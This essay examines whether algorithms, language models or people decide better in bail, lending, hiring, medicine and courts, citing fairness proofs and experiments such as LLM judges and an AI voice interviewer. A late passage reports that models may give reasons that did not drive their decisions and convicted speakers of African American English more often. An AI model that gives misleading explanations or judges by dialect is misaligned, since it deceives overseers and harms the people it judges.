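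When the proxy is biased, giving an algorithm more information can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with similar arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. Knowing the neighbourhood improves a forecast of future arrests, since police are more likely to arrest this person again, but it leads the algorithm to wrongly rate this person as more likely to commit another crime. So the Better Together Argument's premise that more information is better can be false even for a machine that uses the information perfectly, if its designers have given it the wrong outcome to predict.

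### Predictions that change the outcome

People who forecast someone's behaviour often act on the forecast, which can change the behaviour. Suppose a borrower has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting on a loan at 6 per cent interest. A faulty score puts the chance at 20 per cent, so the lender charges 14 per cent, and the higher payments raise the real chance of default to 20 per cent. If this happens to many borrowers, the score will look accurate. Wang and colleagues note that the premium on a loan can reduce the chance of repayment, and cite evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

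Acting on a forecast can also hide a danger. One algorithm learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely than others to need readmission. The records were correct, but doctors tended to send these patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the algorithm to decide who could do without intensive care would have put patients with asthma at risk.

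Solove and Matsumi go too far when they conclude that it is impossible to assess the accuracy of many algorithms. The lender could offer the ordinary rate to a random sample of high-scoring borrowers and see how many default. In New York, the differences between lenient and strict judges created a natural experiment that provided similar evidence. But a lender may have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and a company that sells the same tool everywhere has little reason to test it separately for each customer.

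Advocates of prediction sometimes compare these decisions to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like this. Suppose two students are equally likely to drop out of college, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city. Both would get the same forecast, but tutoring might keep the first in college and wouldn't help the second. Bail is closer to the umbrella case, since jail almost guarantees that a defendant will not miss court. But a judge who could send a text reminder instead would also need to know which defendants would respond to one.

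These problems are part of a broader case by Wang and colleagues against what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them accordingly. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight for close study. Their seven objections also include the limits of predicting people's lives, the mismatch between training data and the places where people use the tools, and the lack of a good way to challenge a decision. They found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in each of the eight systems, and conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can justify them.

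Several of the objections also apply to people. A bail judge who relies on experience learns mostly from arrests, sees only how released defendants behave, and changes defendants' futures by jailing them. If only developers have to justify themselves, the existing arrangement stays in place, however bad it is. Judges in New York might have had difficulty justifying their decisions by the same standard, given the simulated gains from an algorithm there.

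The comparison with a simple public rule is harder for advocates of prediction to answer. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age of 16 with a driving test and a statistical risk evaluation. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenage drivers, even though it will license 10 per cent more of them. But families can't plan for when a child will be able to drive, and those who fail can't find out why. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are more likely to fail. The safety gains also disappear in the story, but only because Wang and colleagues wrote it that way. Many people would probably object even if the gains lasted. An age limit also keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road, but everyone can understand it and everyone eventually reaches it. It can be reasonable to prefer a less accurate rule for those reasons.

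### Standards of fairness that conflict

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. But COMPAS met another standard of fairness, calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. Wang and colleagues cite mathematical proofs that when groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot also give them equal false alarm rates.

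In a simple version of the conflict, a score either flags a person or doesn't. There are two groups of 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in group A and 25 in group B. The score flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 25 |
| People who would not reoffend | 50 | 75 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 15 |
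| Harmless people flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 40% | 13% |

A harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get a false flag as a harmless person in group B. The score does not have to treat anybody differently because of their group for this to happen. If *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders caught, and *r* the share of flags that are right, then

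false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × c

With *r* and *c* both at 0.6, the last two terms multiply to 0.4 in both groups, but the first term is 1 in group A and one-third in group B. So the false alarm rates must differ unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, the flags are never wrong, or the score flags nobody who reoffends.

A court could make the false alarm rates equal by giving up one of the other standards. For example, it could flag 30 harmless people in group B instead of 10 and still catch 15 reoffenders. The false alarm rate would then be 40 per cent in both groups, but a flag would be right 60 per cent of the time in group A and a third of the time in group B. A judge who knew this would have to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

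Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that people who care about both accuracy and fairness have good reason to judge an algorithm by a weighted sum of its scores for each. Officials who use such a sum must say how much accuracy they would give up for a given gain in fairness, just as they must compare the two kinds of error when they choose *w*. The method doesn't determine what the weights should be.

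The formula holds for anyone who sorts people into risky and safe, so it isn't a reason to prefer human judges to algorithms. A judge who never saw a score would face the same conflict, although it would be harder to notice.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would have been just if the journalists had found no racial disparity. Some critics object to jailing anyone for a crime they have not yet committed, and equal error rates would not address that objection. Narayanan, who also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, does not take a side on pretrial detention, but he complains that the debate about disparities has distracted people from the question of whether it is just.

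### The cost of fairness

If making a score fairer also makes it less accurate, courts may release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that critics overstate this harm because they measure accuracy by rearrests. Police arrest black people more readily for some offences. According to survey data the paper cites, black people make up an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of drug arrests. A fairer score might therefore predict arrests less accurately but crimes more accurately.

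In the example of the two groups, suppose that 50 people in each group reoffend, but police catch all of those in group A and only half of those in group B, so the numbers rearrested are 50 and 25. A score that flagged equal numbers in both groups would then look less accurate but be closer to the truth. If only 30 people in group B reoffend, flagging equal numbers would overcorrect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that the adjustment does not reduce public safety only if it is no larger than the bias in the arrests.

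To test the effect of an adjustment, they trained a standard model on the COMPAS data, then required it to rate black defendants as high-risk about as often as other defendants. The number of people it wrongly rated as high-risk fell from 90 to 3, but the number of people police rearrested after it had rated them low-risk rose from 231 to 421. The adjustment therefore also made the model much more lenient towards everyone, which makes it hard to isolate how much the fairness requirement itself reduced accuracy. Of the 190 additional people the model missed, 47 were not black, and bias against black people in arrests can't explain those errors.

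It is also unclear whether the adjustment was the right size. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that black defendants' risk scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher than those of otherwise similar people. Before the adjustment, their model rated black defendants as high-risk about 2.7 times as often as others, and the adjustment removed almost all of that difference. Removing it would be correct if the groups reoffend at the same rate and their different criminal records reflect only policing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, but also that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes. They are right that a loss of accuracy in predicting arrests doesn't prove harm to society, but they haven't ruled it out.

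Their second argument doesn't depend on the true crime rate. They cite Emily Black and colleagues, who point out that several models can usually predict the same outcome equally well, some with smaller racial disparities than others. A developer who hasn't looked for the fairer models can't say that fairness would reduce accuracy. This is a good reason to look, but it doesn't show that developers can remove a large disparity without losing accuracy. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared many adjusted versions of their own model, the fairer ones tended to predict rearrests less accurately.

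### Consistent and inconsistent bias

Solove and Matsumi argue that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias, but the strength of their argument depends partly on how many chances a person gets.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If their recruiters make these mistakes independently, all ten will reject only about six qualified applicants in a million. If the employers all use the same algorithm with the same error rate, all ten will reject the same 30 per cent. The average number of wrongful rejections per qualified applicant is three in both cases, but the shared algorithm concentrates them on the same people. Even a shared algorithm that wrongly rejected only 10 per cent would shut far more qualified applicants out of all ten employers than the recruiters would.

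Real recruiters don't make independent mistakes, because they often share prejudices. If each of the ten wrongly rejected a random 60 per cent of qualified applicants with foreign names, about 0.6 per cent of those applicants would get no offers. The rest would get at least one because the recruiters were inconsistent, though they would face many more rejections than other people. Employers with a shared algorithm would also compete for the same favoured applicants, and employers that lost out might move further down the list.

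The argument is much weaker in sentencing. Defendants can't choose their judge, so someone who draws an unusually harsh one gains nothing from the moderation of the others. One advantage of algorithms, according to Sunstein, is that they "prevent unequal treatment". Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistent decisions may reflect society's own disagreement, but each defendant still gets only one judge's view.

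Consistency can also hide arbitrary choices. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kristian Lum and co-authors on models that predict missed court dates. The models' forecasts for individuals were so uncertain that people with the same true risk could be put in very different risk groups. If a developer has two equally accurate models that disagree about a particular defendant, the choice between them may be as arbitrary as which judge is on duty. The chosen model will then give every similar defendant the same result.

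Defenders of algorithms reply that an algorithm's bias is easier to find and correct than a person's. Narayanan agrees that bias is relatively easy to measure in a centralised automated system. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening CVs after discovering that it was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Research on health costs also supports this view. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a method that can identify a biased proxy using the records of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

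But someone has to examine the algorithm, and needs the data to do it. Narayanan says that successful corrections are surprisingly rare and that the ones he lists wouldn't have happened without public scrutiny. He adds that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits but have not, as far as he knows, let independent auditors test whether the software identifies good employees. When journalists tested one video interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video greatly raised the candidate's score. A tool like that could pass a bias audit and still reject people for no good reason. So algorithms do have an advantage over people, but it depends on who is allowed to examine them and whether their owners have a reason to fix them.

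### Emotion and mercy

Solove and Matsumi quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are "suffused with intelligence and discernment" and involve an awareness of what is valuable. Critics of human judgement usually treat emotion as a source of error, but on her view, a judge who feels pity for a defendant who stole to feed her children has noticed something about the case that matters morally. Solove and Matsumi also quote the law professor Aziz Huq, who wrote in 2020 that machine decisions were "not presently appropriate" where ethical questions are involved.

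This doesn't show that the decision-maker has to feel something each time. Legislators moved by pity can write a rule that reduces the sentence for theft out of need, and a clerk or a computer can apply it. Mercy is harder to put into a rule because it usually means making an exception for someone whom a fair rule would punish. If a law listed every ground for mercy, a defendant who met one of them would have a right to the lower sentence and wouldn't need mercy. Solove and Matsumi note that people have debated since antiquity whether to apply the law rigidly or make exceptions out of compassion. An algorithm trained on past acts of mercy could imitate them, but it would have difficulty with a reason for mercy that no judge had recognised before.

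The discretion that lets judges show mercy also lets them act on worse feelings. In the study that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe, the Virginia judges who were lenient to young defendants also gave black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. Angelova and colleagues found that vivid cases of violence made the weaker bail judges harsher towards other defendants. So a defender of mercy needs to show that judges give it to the people who deserve it. One compromise would let judges reduce the sentence that a rule recommends but not increase it. Judges could still create racial disparities by being more merciful to white defendants, but they could no longer exceed the recommended sentence out of anger.

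### How people feel about being judged by a machine

People also care how decisions about them are made, as well as what the result is. In experiments on personnel decisions, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people considered an algorithm less fair than a human manager who made the same decision, because they thought the algorithm reduced them to numbers and left out qualitative information and context. Ordinary people thus share the objection that numbers crowd out qualitative judgement. Their reaction alone doesn't show that the objection is correct, since people can feel properly understood by an interviewer whose predictions are worse than a formula's.

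Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found a similar gap in perceived fairness between human and machine judges. The gap narrowed when the machine's process included a hearing, which suggests that people dislike machine judges partly because they get no chance to speak. Human officials often deny people that chance too. A benefits office that rejects claims by form letter, for example, offers no hearing, so replacing its clerks with an algorithm may take away less than replacing a judge would.

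Narayanan argues that some automated assessments are demeaning even when they treat all groups equally. Job applicants may have to answer set questions on video with nobody listening, or play a game in which they inflate a virtual balloon, and guess what will earn a high score. Employers use these tests mostly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them. A hearing or an appeal might help, but Wang and colleagues point out that a real chance to contest decisions reduces the savings that developers promise.

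## Language models compared with doctors, judges and interviewers

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. It can take a doctor's notes, a witness statement or an interview transcript as input without anyone first turning them into codes. The argument that numbers crowd out qualitative judgement has as its first premise that institutions collect only the facts they can code, and language models weaken that premise. In the Fragile Families survey, Hennessey's fights with her mother were recorded as "not very close", but a language model could take her own description. Context that nobody wrote down is still lost, and a model may give the wrong weight to a fact it does take in.

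An exam for Polish judges illustrates that last problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the exam that qualifies people to sit on the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 was more than 97 per cent accurate at picking out details such as dates, parties and procedural steps. But all three models did badly at substantive legal analysis, though the most advanced ones wrote rulings that could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. The exam doesn't show that people do better, because the examiners' figure is a standard for candidates and not a measure of how they actually perform.

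### Diagnosis from written cases

Medicine has some of the most careful comparisons, partly because a diagnosis usually has a right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from the end of 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

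For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. The examiners didn't know which group had written an answer. The median score was 74 per cent for doctors without GPT-4 and 76 per cent for doctors with it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt written by the researchers, scored 92 per cent.

After statistical adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, but the confidence interval ran from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit from giving doctors GPT-4, though it could have missed a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, with an interval from 2 to 30 points. That interval is wide partly because GPT-4 went through the six cases only three times.

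The doctors would have scored far higher if they had copied the answers that the researchers got from GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the difference. The researchers had refined their prompts over several attempts, whereas the doctors wrote their own. Of the 25 doctors with GPT-4, 16 had never used it before or had used it less than once a month. Some doctors may also have seen a correct answer and rejected it. Either explanation would mean that giving doctors a good tool isn't enough, but better training in prompts would help only if the prompts were the problem.

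GPT-4's 92 per cent is a share of the available marks, not of the cases it diagnosed correctly. Most of the marks were for the reasoning and next steps, and the most likely diagnosis earned at most two points per case. This format suits a program that can write a full answer in seconds, while the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case. A doctor who wrote less could have reached the same diagnosis, although thoroughness also matters in medicine.

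The trial also tested only how well doctors and GPT-4 combined facts that somebody else had gathered. Goh and colleagues replaced technical terms that might give away a diagnosis, so that "livedo reticularis" became "purple, red, lacy rash", but a doctor had still noticed the rash and described it. Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, was more realistic. It asked 92 doctors to choose tests and treatments in five cases based on real patients, with information arriving in stages, but experts had still decided what information to provide. A patient who plays down chest pain, for example, would be a harder test than a written case that reports the pain accurately.

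### Precedent and sympathy

Legal cases often lack an agreed answer, so researchers have looked at which facts change a decision. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant details about the defendant between judges. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's details. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the more and less sympathetic defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

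Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in Spamann and Klöhn (2024), *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, which compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite law schools. The students' decisions followed the law, while the judges' followed their sympathies.

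Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it to consider sympathy and, separately, to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but neither instruction worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, argues that if experienced judges are better at the job than students, then a model that decides like a student, as GPT-4o did, lacks something that judges have. But judges may be better than students in other ways, such as managing a trial or assessing a witness, and still be worse at ignoring irrelevant details.

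*AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* excerpts a column that says the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom". The case for fallibility is that the appeal concerned a question of law, and a defendant's likeable qualities had no bearing on it. Sympathy might be a good reason to shorten a sentence but is a poor reason to interpret a law differently. The judges also didn't mention sympathy in their reasons, so nobody could have challenged its influence.

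On the other hand, the precedent was weak, so the judges may have been right to give it little weight, and GPT-4o may have given it too much. The evidence about the judges is also thin, since there were only about 15 for each defendant. A difference of 45 percentage points comes to roughly seven decisions, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect of precedent. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) describes a larger experiment, in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. It found no effect of sympathy and, at best, weak evidence that the law affected their decisions. If judges departed from the law because they had a practised sense of when sympathy should count, one might expect sympathy to have affected their decisions in this experiment too.

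*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner described another test, on choice of law (which jurisdiction's law applies to a case). Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. The models' advantage is easier to accept here, because getting the facts wrong isn't a sign of wisdom. Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He still doubts that strict rule-following makes a good judge.

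*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is the most extensive comparison. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, it compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases in which legal rules and justice conflicted. People balanced the two, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models gave justice little weight, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

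Suppose a lease allows eviction whenever the rent is late. One tenant is a day late because she was in hospital, and another has paid nothing for a year. A judge might give the first tenant more time and evict the second. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would tend to evict both if told to apply the law, and to ignore the lease if told to do justice. Whoever writes the instruction would largely settle the balance between law and justice before anyone considered the tenants' circumstances. Reading the whole file may therefore not be enough for a machine to make sensible exceptions.

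Katz and Zamir's results also count against the Claude-written summary's claim that formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. GPT-4o was one of the models that disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, so its formalism depends at least partly on its instructions. Asking models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do also made them somewhat less formalist in this study, though they remained much more rigid than people. Other wording or later models might produce a better balance.

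### Consistency and bias

Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. The same seems true of sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The paper presents this closeness as evidence that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately.

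That conclusion depends heavily on using the judges' average as the standard. A program that always returned the average would get a perfect score, even if judges as a group were far too harsh. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that models that do better by this standard are closer to any plausible correct answer. That isn't always true. Suppose the judges' sentences average eight years with a standard deviation of three, and a model always gives nine. If eight years is right, the model's mean squared error is 1 and the judges' is 9. But if three years is right, the model's is 36 and the judges' is 25 + 9 = 34. The model then does slightly worse, although it is much closer to the judges' average than a typical judge is.

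A model's measured noise also depends on what the researcher keeps fixed. Suppose a model recommends about six years in prison for one version of an instruction and about four years when the wording changes slightly. Repeating the first version a hundred times would reveal almost no noise, but two courts that worded their instructions differently could give the same offender sentences that differed by about two years. The same could happen if the courts used different models. A court system would have to use the same model and prompt everywhere to get the full benefit of consistency, and any mistake in them would then affect every case.

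*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sexual assault case that other researchers had already given to human mock jurors. The study varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting, and collected 2,304 responses. The models were more consistent than the human jurors but had a similar racial bias, which in this experiment was against white defendants. They also rated guilt as more likely when the assault was reported sooner, whereas the delay had little effect on people.

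The models gave a slightly higher probability of guilt than people did, averaging 64 per cent against 59, but returned guilty verdicts only 21 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for people. They apparently applied a higher threshold for conviction. This could be an improvement in a criminal trial, where the standard of proof is meant to be high, but the experiment can't show whose verdicts were more accurate because the case had no known answer.

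Letting a model read people's own words answers the complaint about lost information, but it can also introduce bias that a coded database would leave out. Sun and colleagues cite research by Valentin Hofmann and others in which language models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English than speakers of standard American English, and recommended harsher punishments for them, even though the text never mentioned race. A court could delete the field for race from a database, but it can't easily remove all signs of a person's background from their testimony without changing what they said.

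An auditor who checks only the overall results may miss such bias. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of a partly automated public employment service between 2017 and 2022. The audit covered about 497,000 records that paired a candidate with a vacancy. Outcomes looked equal in aggregate, but there were disparities by salary, by age and between people in particular combinations of groups. For instance, if a system favours women for low-paid jobs and men for well-paid ones, the total numbers of women and men may still be equal.

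Language models can also produce reasons for their decisions, which risk scores don't. But Posner warned in his lecture that these reasons may not be what produced the decision. A model could deny a claim because of the claimant's dialect and then produce a plausible paragraph about the evidence. Human judges have the same problem. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced their decisions, but they didn't mention it in their reasons. A model is easier to test, however, because a researcher can change one detail and rerun the case thousands of times, while a judge who sees the case twice will remember it. These tests give an auditor better evidence than the model's own explanation.

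Having to give reasons can change people's decisions, but Katz and Zamir found that it had little effect on the models' decisions. If that is true more generally, requiring written reasons would help others check a model's decision but would do little to improve it, so a safeguard designed for judges may not work the same way for models.

### Job interviews by a voice agent

In the medical and legal tests, people had already gathered the facts. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied an AI voice agent that gathered information itself by interviewing job applicants. They worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The agent interviewed some applicants, human recruiters interviewed others, and a third group could choose between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, asked follow-up questions,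 and told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer. This reverses the arrangement that Meehl and Dawes recommended, in which people supply the facts and a formula combines them. The trial therefore tests whether a machine can interview, but not whether it can choose whom to hire.

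The company received 70,884 applications. The main comparison in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* covers the 53,660 applicants whom the researchers assigned directly to a recruiter or the agent. The company's recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse, but 9.73 per cent of applicants in the AI group received offers, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group. That is about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, or a 12 per cent increase. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. The AI group had better results even though 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7 per cent of cases.

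The extra offers alone wouldn't show that the agent was a better interviewer, because recruiters reviewed human interviews only if they had conducted them themselves, and they may have been more generous when reviewing an interview by the AI. But if they had merely lowered their standards, the people they hired would probably have been less likely to stay. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to be there a month later. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

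The reason the outcomes improved is less clear. Jabarian and Henkel found that the agent's interviews were more structured and consistent, and contained more information relevant to hiring. They argue that differences in how recruiters conduct interviews add noise to the information employers receive. If so, noise affects how people gather facts as well as how they judge them. But the difference in coverage was small: 42 per cent of AI interviews met their standard for a comprehensive interview, against 39 per cent of human ones.

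Another possible explanation is that recruiters weighted the information differently. When they reviewed an AI interview, they relied less on the interview score and more on the applicant's language test than when they had conducted the interview themselves. Dana and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could improve decisions, because people tend to give interviews too much weight. The agent's success might therefore come partly from having recruiters judge interviews they didn't conduct. An employer could test this cheaply by having one recruiter conduct each interview and another review it.

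Applicants mostly accepted the AI interviewer. They were about as likely to recommend the company after either kind of interview, although they found the AI less natural. In the AI group, 3.30 per cent reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 per cent in the human group. These are applicants' impressions, so they don't establish how much discrimination took place. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. They knew that a human would make the hiring decision, so this result doesn't contradict the experiments in which people thought automated personnel decisions unfair. Applicants who chose the AI tended to have lower test scores, so an employer who let people choose and then compared the two groups would underestimate how well the AI worked.

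The financial case is less certain than the hiring results. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, which offsets some of the time they saved by not conducting the interviews. The results also come from one company and one type of job, in a labour market where 30 days in the post counted as a success. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended, though the company had no role in the analysis. An employer filling senior posts would need to know whether the agent could also assess the qualities that make a good manager, which may not show in the first month.

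## Experiments on people and machines deciding together

To look for synergy, researchers have to compare people alone, the machine alone, and the two together on the same task. The trial that gave American doctors GPT-4 included all three, and the doctors with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. Many other experiments have had similar results, and simple arithmetic helps explain why.

### The arithmetic of combination

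Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person is right in 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely than usual to be wrong in the cases the machine gets wrong. Then both are right in 56 cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 100) and both are wrong in 6. They disagree in the remaining 38, where the machine is right 24 times and the person 14 times.

If the pair keeps every answer they agree on, its accuracy depends on how it settles the disagreements. When it settles a share *s* of them correctly,

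correct cases = 56 + 38*s*

Someone who always knew which of the two was right would get 94 cases right, and someone who chose between them by tossing a coin would average 75. Always following the machine gives 80, because the machine is right in 63 per cent of the disagreements (24 of 38). A person with the last word must therefore choose the right answer in at least 63 per cent of disagreements to match the machine. They need only 37 per cent (14 of 38) to match their own unaided score, which is worse than tossing a coin, so augmentation is much easier to achieve than synergy.

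To beat the machine, the person has to recognise when they are right and it is wrong. Overruling it improves accuracy only if they are right more than half the time when they do so, but their own answer is right in only 37 per cent of disagreements. The task gets harder as machines improve. If the machine were right in 95 cases out of 100 and the person still in 70, the person would have to settle 89 per cent of disagreements correctly to match it.

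Real errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. The table keeps the person at 70 and the machine at 80 but changes how much their errors overlap.

| Per 100 cases | No shared errors | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 56 | 66 |
| Only the machine right | 30 | 24 | 14 |
| Only the person right | 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 6 | 16 |
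| Correct with a perfect chooser | 100 | 94 | 84 |
| Correct with a coin toss | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Disagreements to settle correctly to match the machine | 60% | 63% | 78% |

When the person and the machine mostly make the same errors, even someone who always chose correctly between their answers would get only four more cases right than the machine alone. A bank that wants a useful second opinion might do better with a slightly less accurate loan officer who makes different mistakes from its algorithm.

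*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person and a machine decide independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If each person is right in 70 per cent of cases, the machine is right in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, the first person and the machine are both right in 56 per cent of cases and disagree in 38 per cent. The second person is right in 70 per cent of the disagreements, which raises the total to 82.6 per cent, better than the machine's 80. The procedure takes 1.38 people per case on average. A majority vote of three people would be right in only 78.4 per cent of cases and would take 2.42 people per case, if the third voted only when the first two disagreed. But if the errors were mostly shared, a tie-breaker who was right in 70 per cent of the disagreements would bring the total to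 78.6 per cent, below the machine alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing sets of human and machine judgements. Two were about skin cancer, two about geopolitical forecasts and one about faked videos. The sixth used the predictions of rearrest that Dressel and Farid had collected from untrained people. The procedure beat a vote of three people in all six, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. But the machine alone did better than the procedure in all six, even on rearrest, where its lead over individual people was small. In every dataset, people and machines agreed more often than would be expected from their accuracy alone. None of these people needed to see the machine's answer, so the procedure can't have fallen short of the machine because people trusted the machine too much or too little.

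Another way to choose between human and machine answers is by confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared the language model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online. The questions ranged from facts and long documents to graduate-level science and spotting deception. On the 952 questions in the final test, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the most common human answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the model's answer with the human one only where the model reported low confidence and, in some versions, the people were confident. The best version scored 69.3 per cent, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance.

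People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15.5 per cent (0.499 × 0.311), so shared errors cut people's opportunities to correct the model by about two-fifths. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when people could help. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have done much better on the specialist questions.

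### The results of 106 experiments

These attempts combined judgements by rule, but in most experiments a person sees the machine's output and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results (effect sizes) from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems it covered.

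They measured each effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table gives the average *g* for augmentation (compared with the person alone) and synergy (compared with the better of the two).

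| Results | Number | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Tasks using images | 164 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Tasks using numerical data | 24 | 0.84 | −1.08 |

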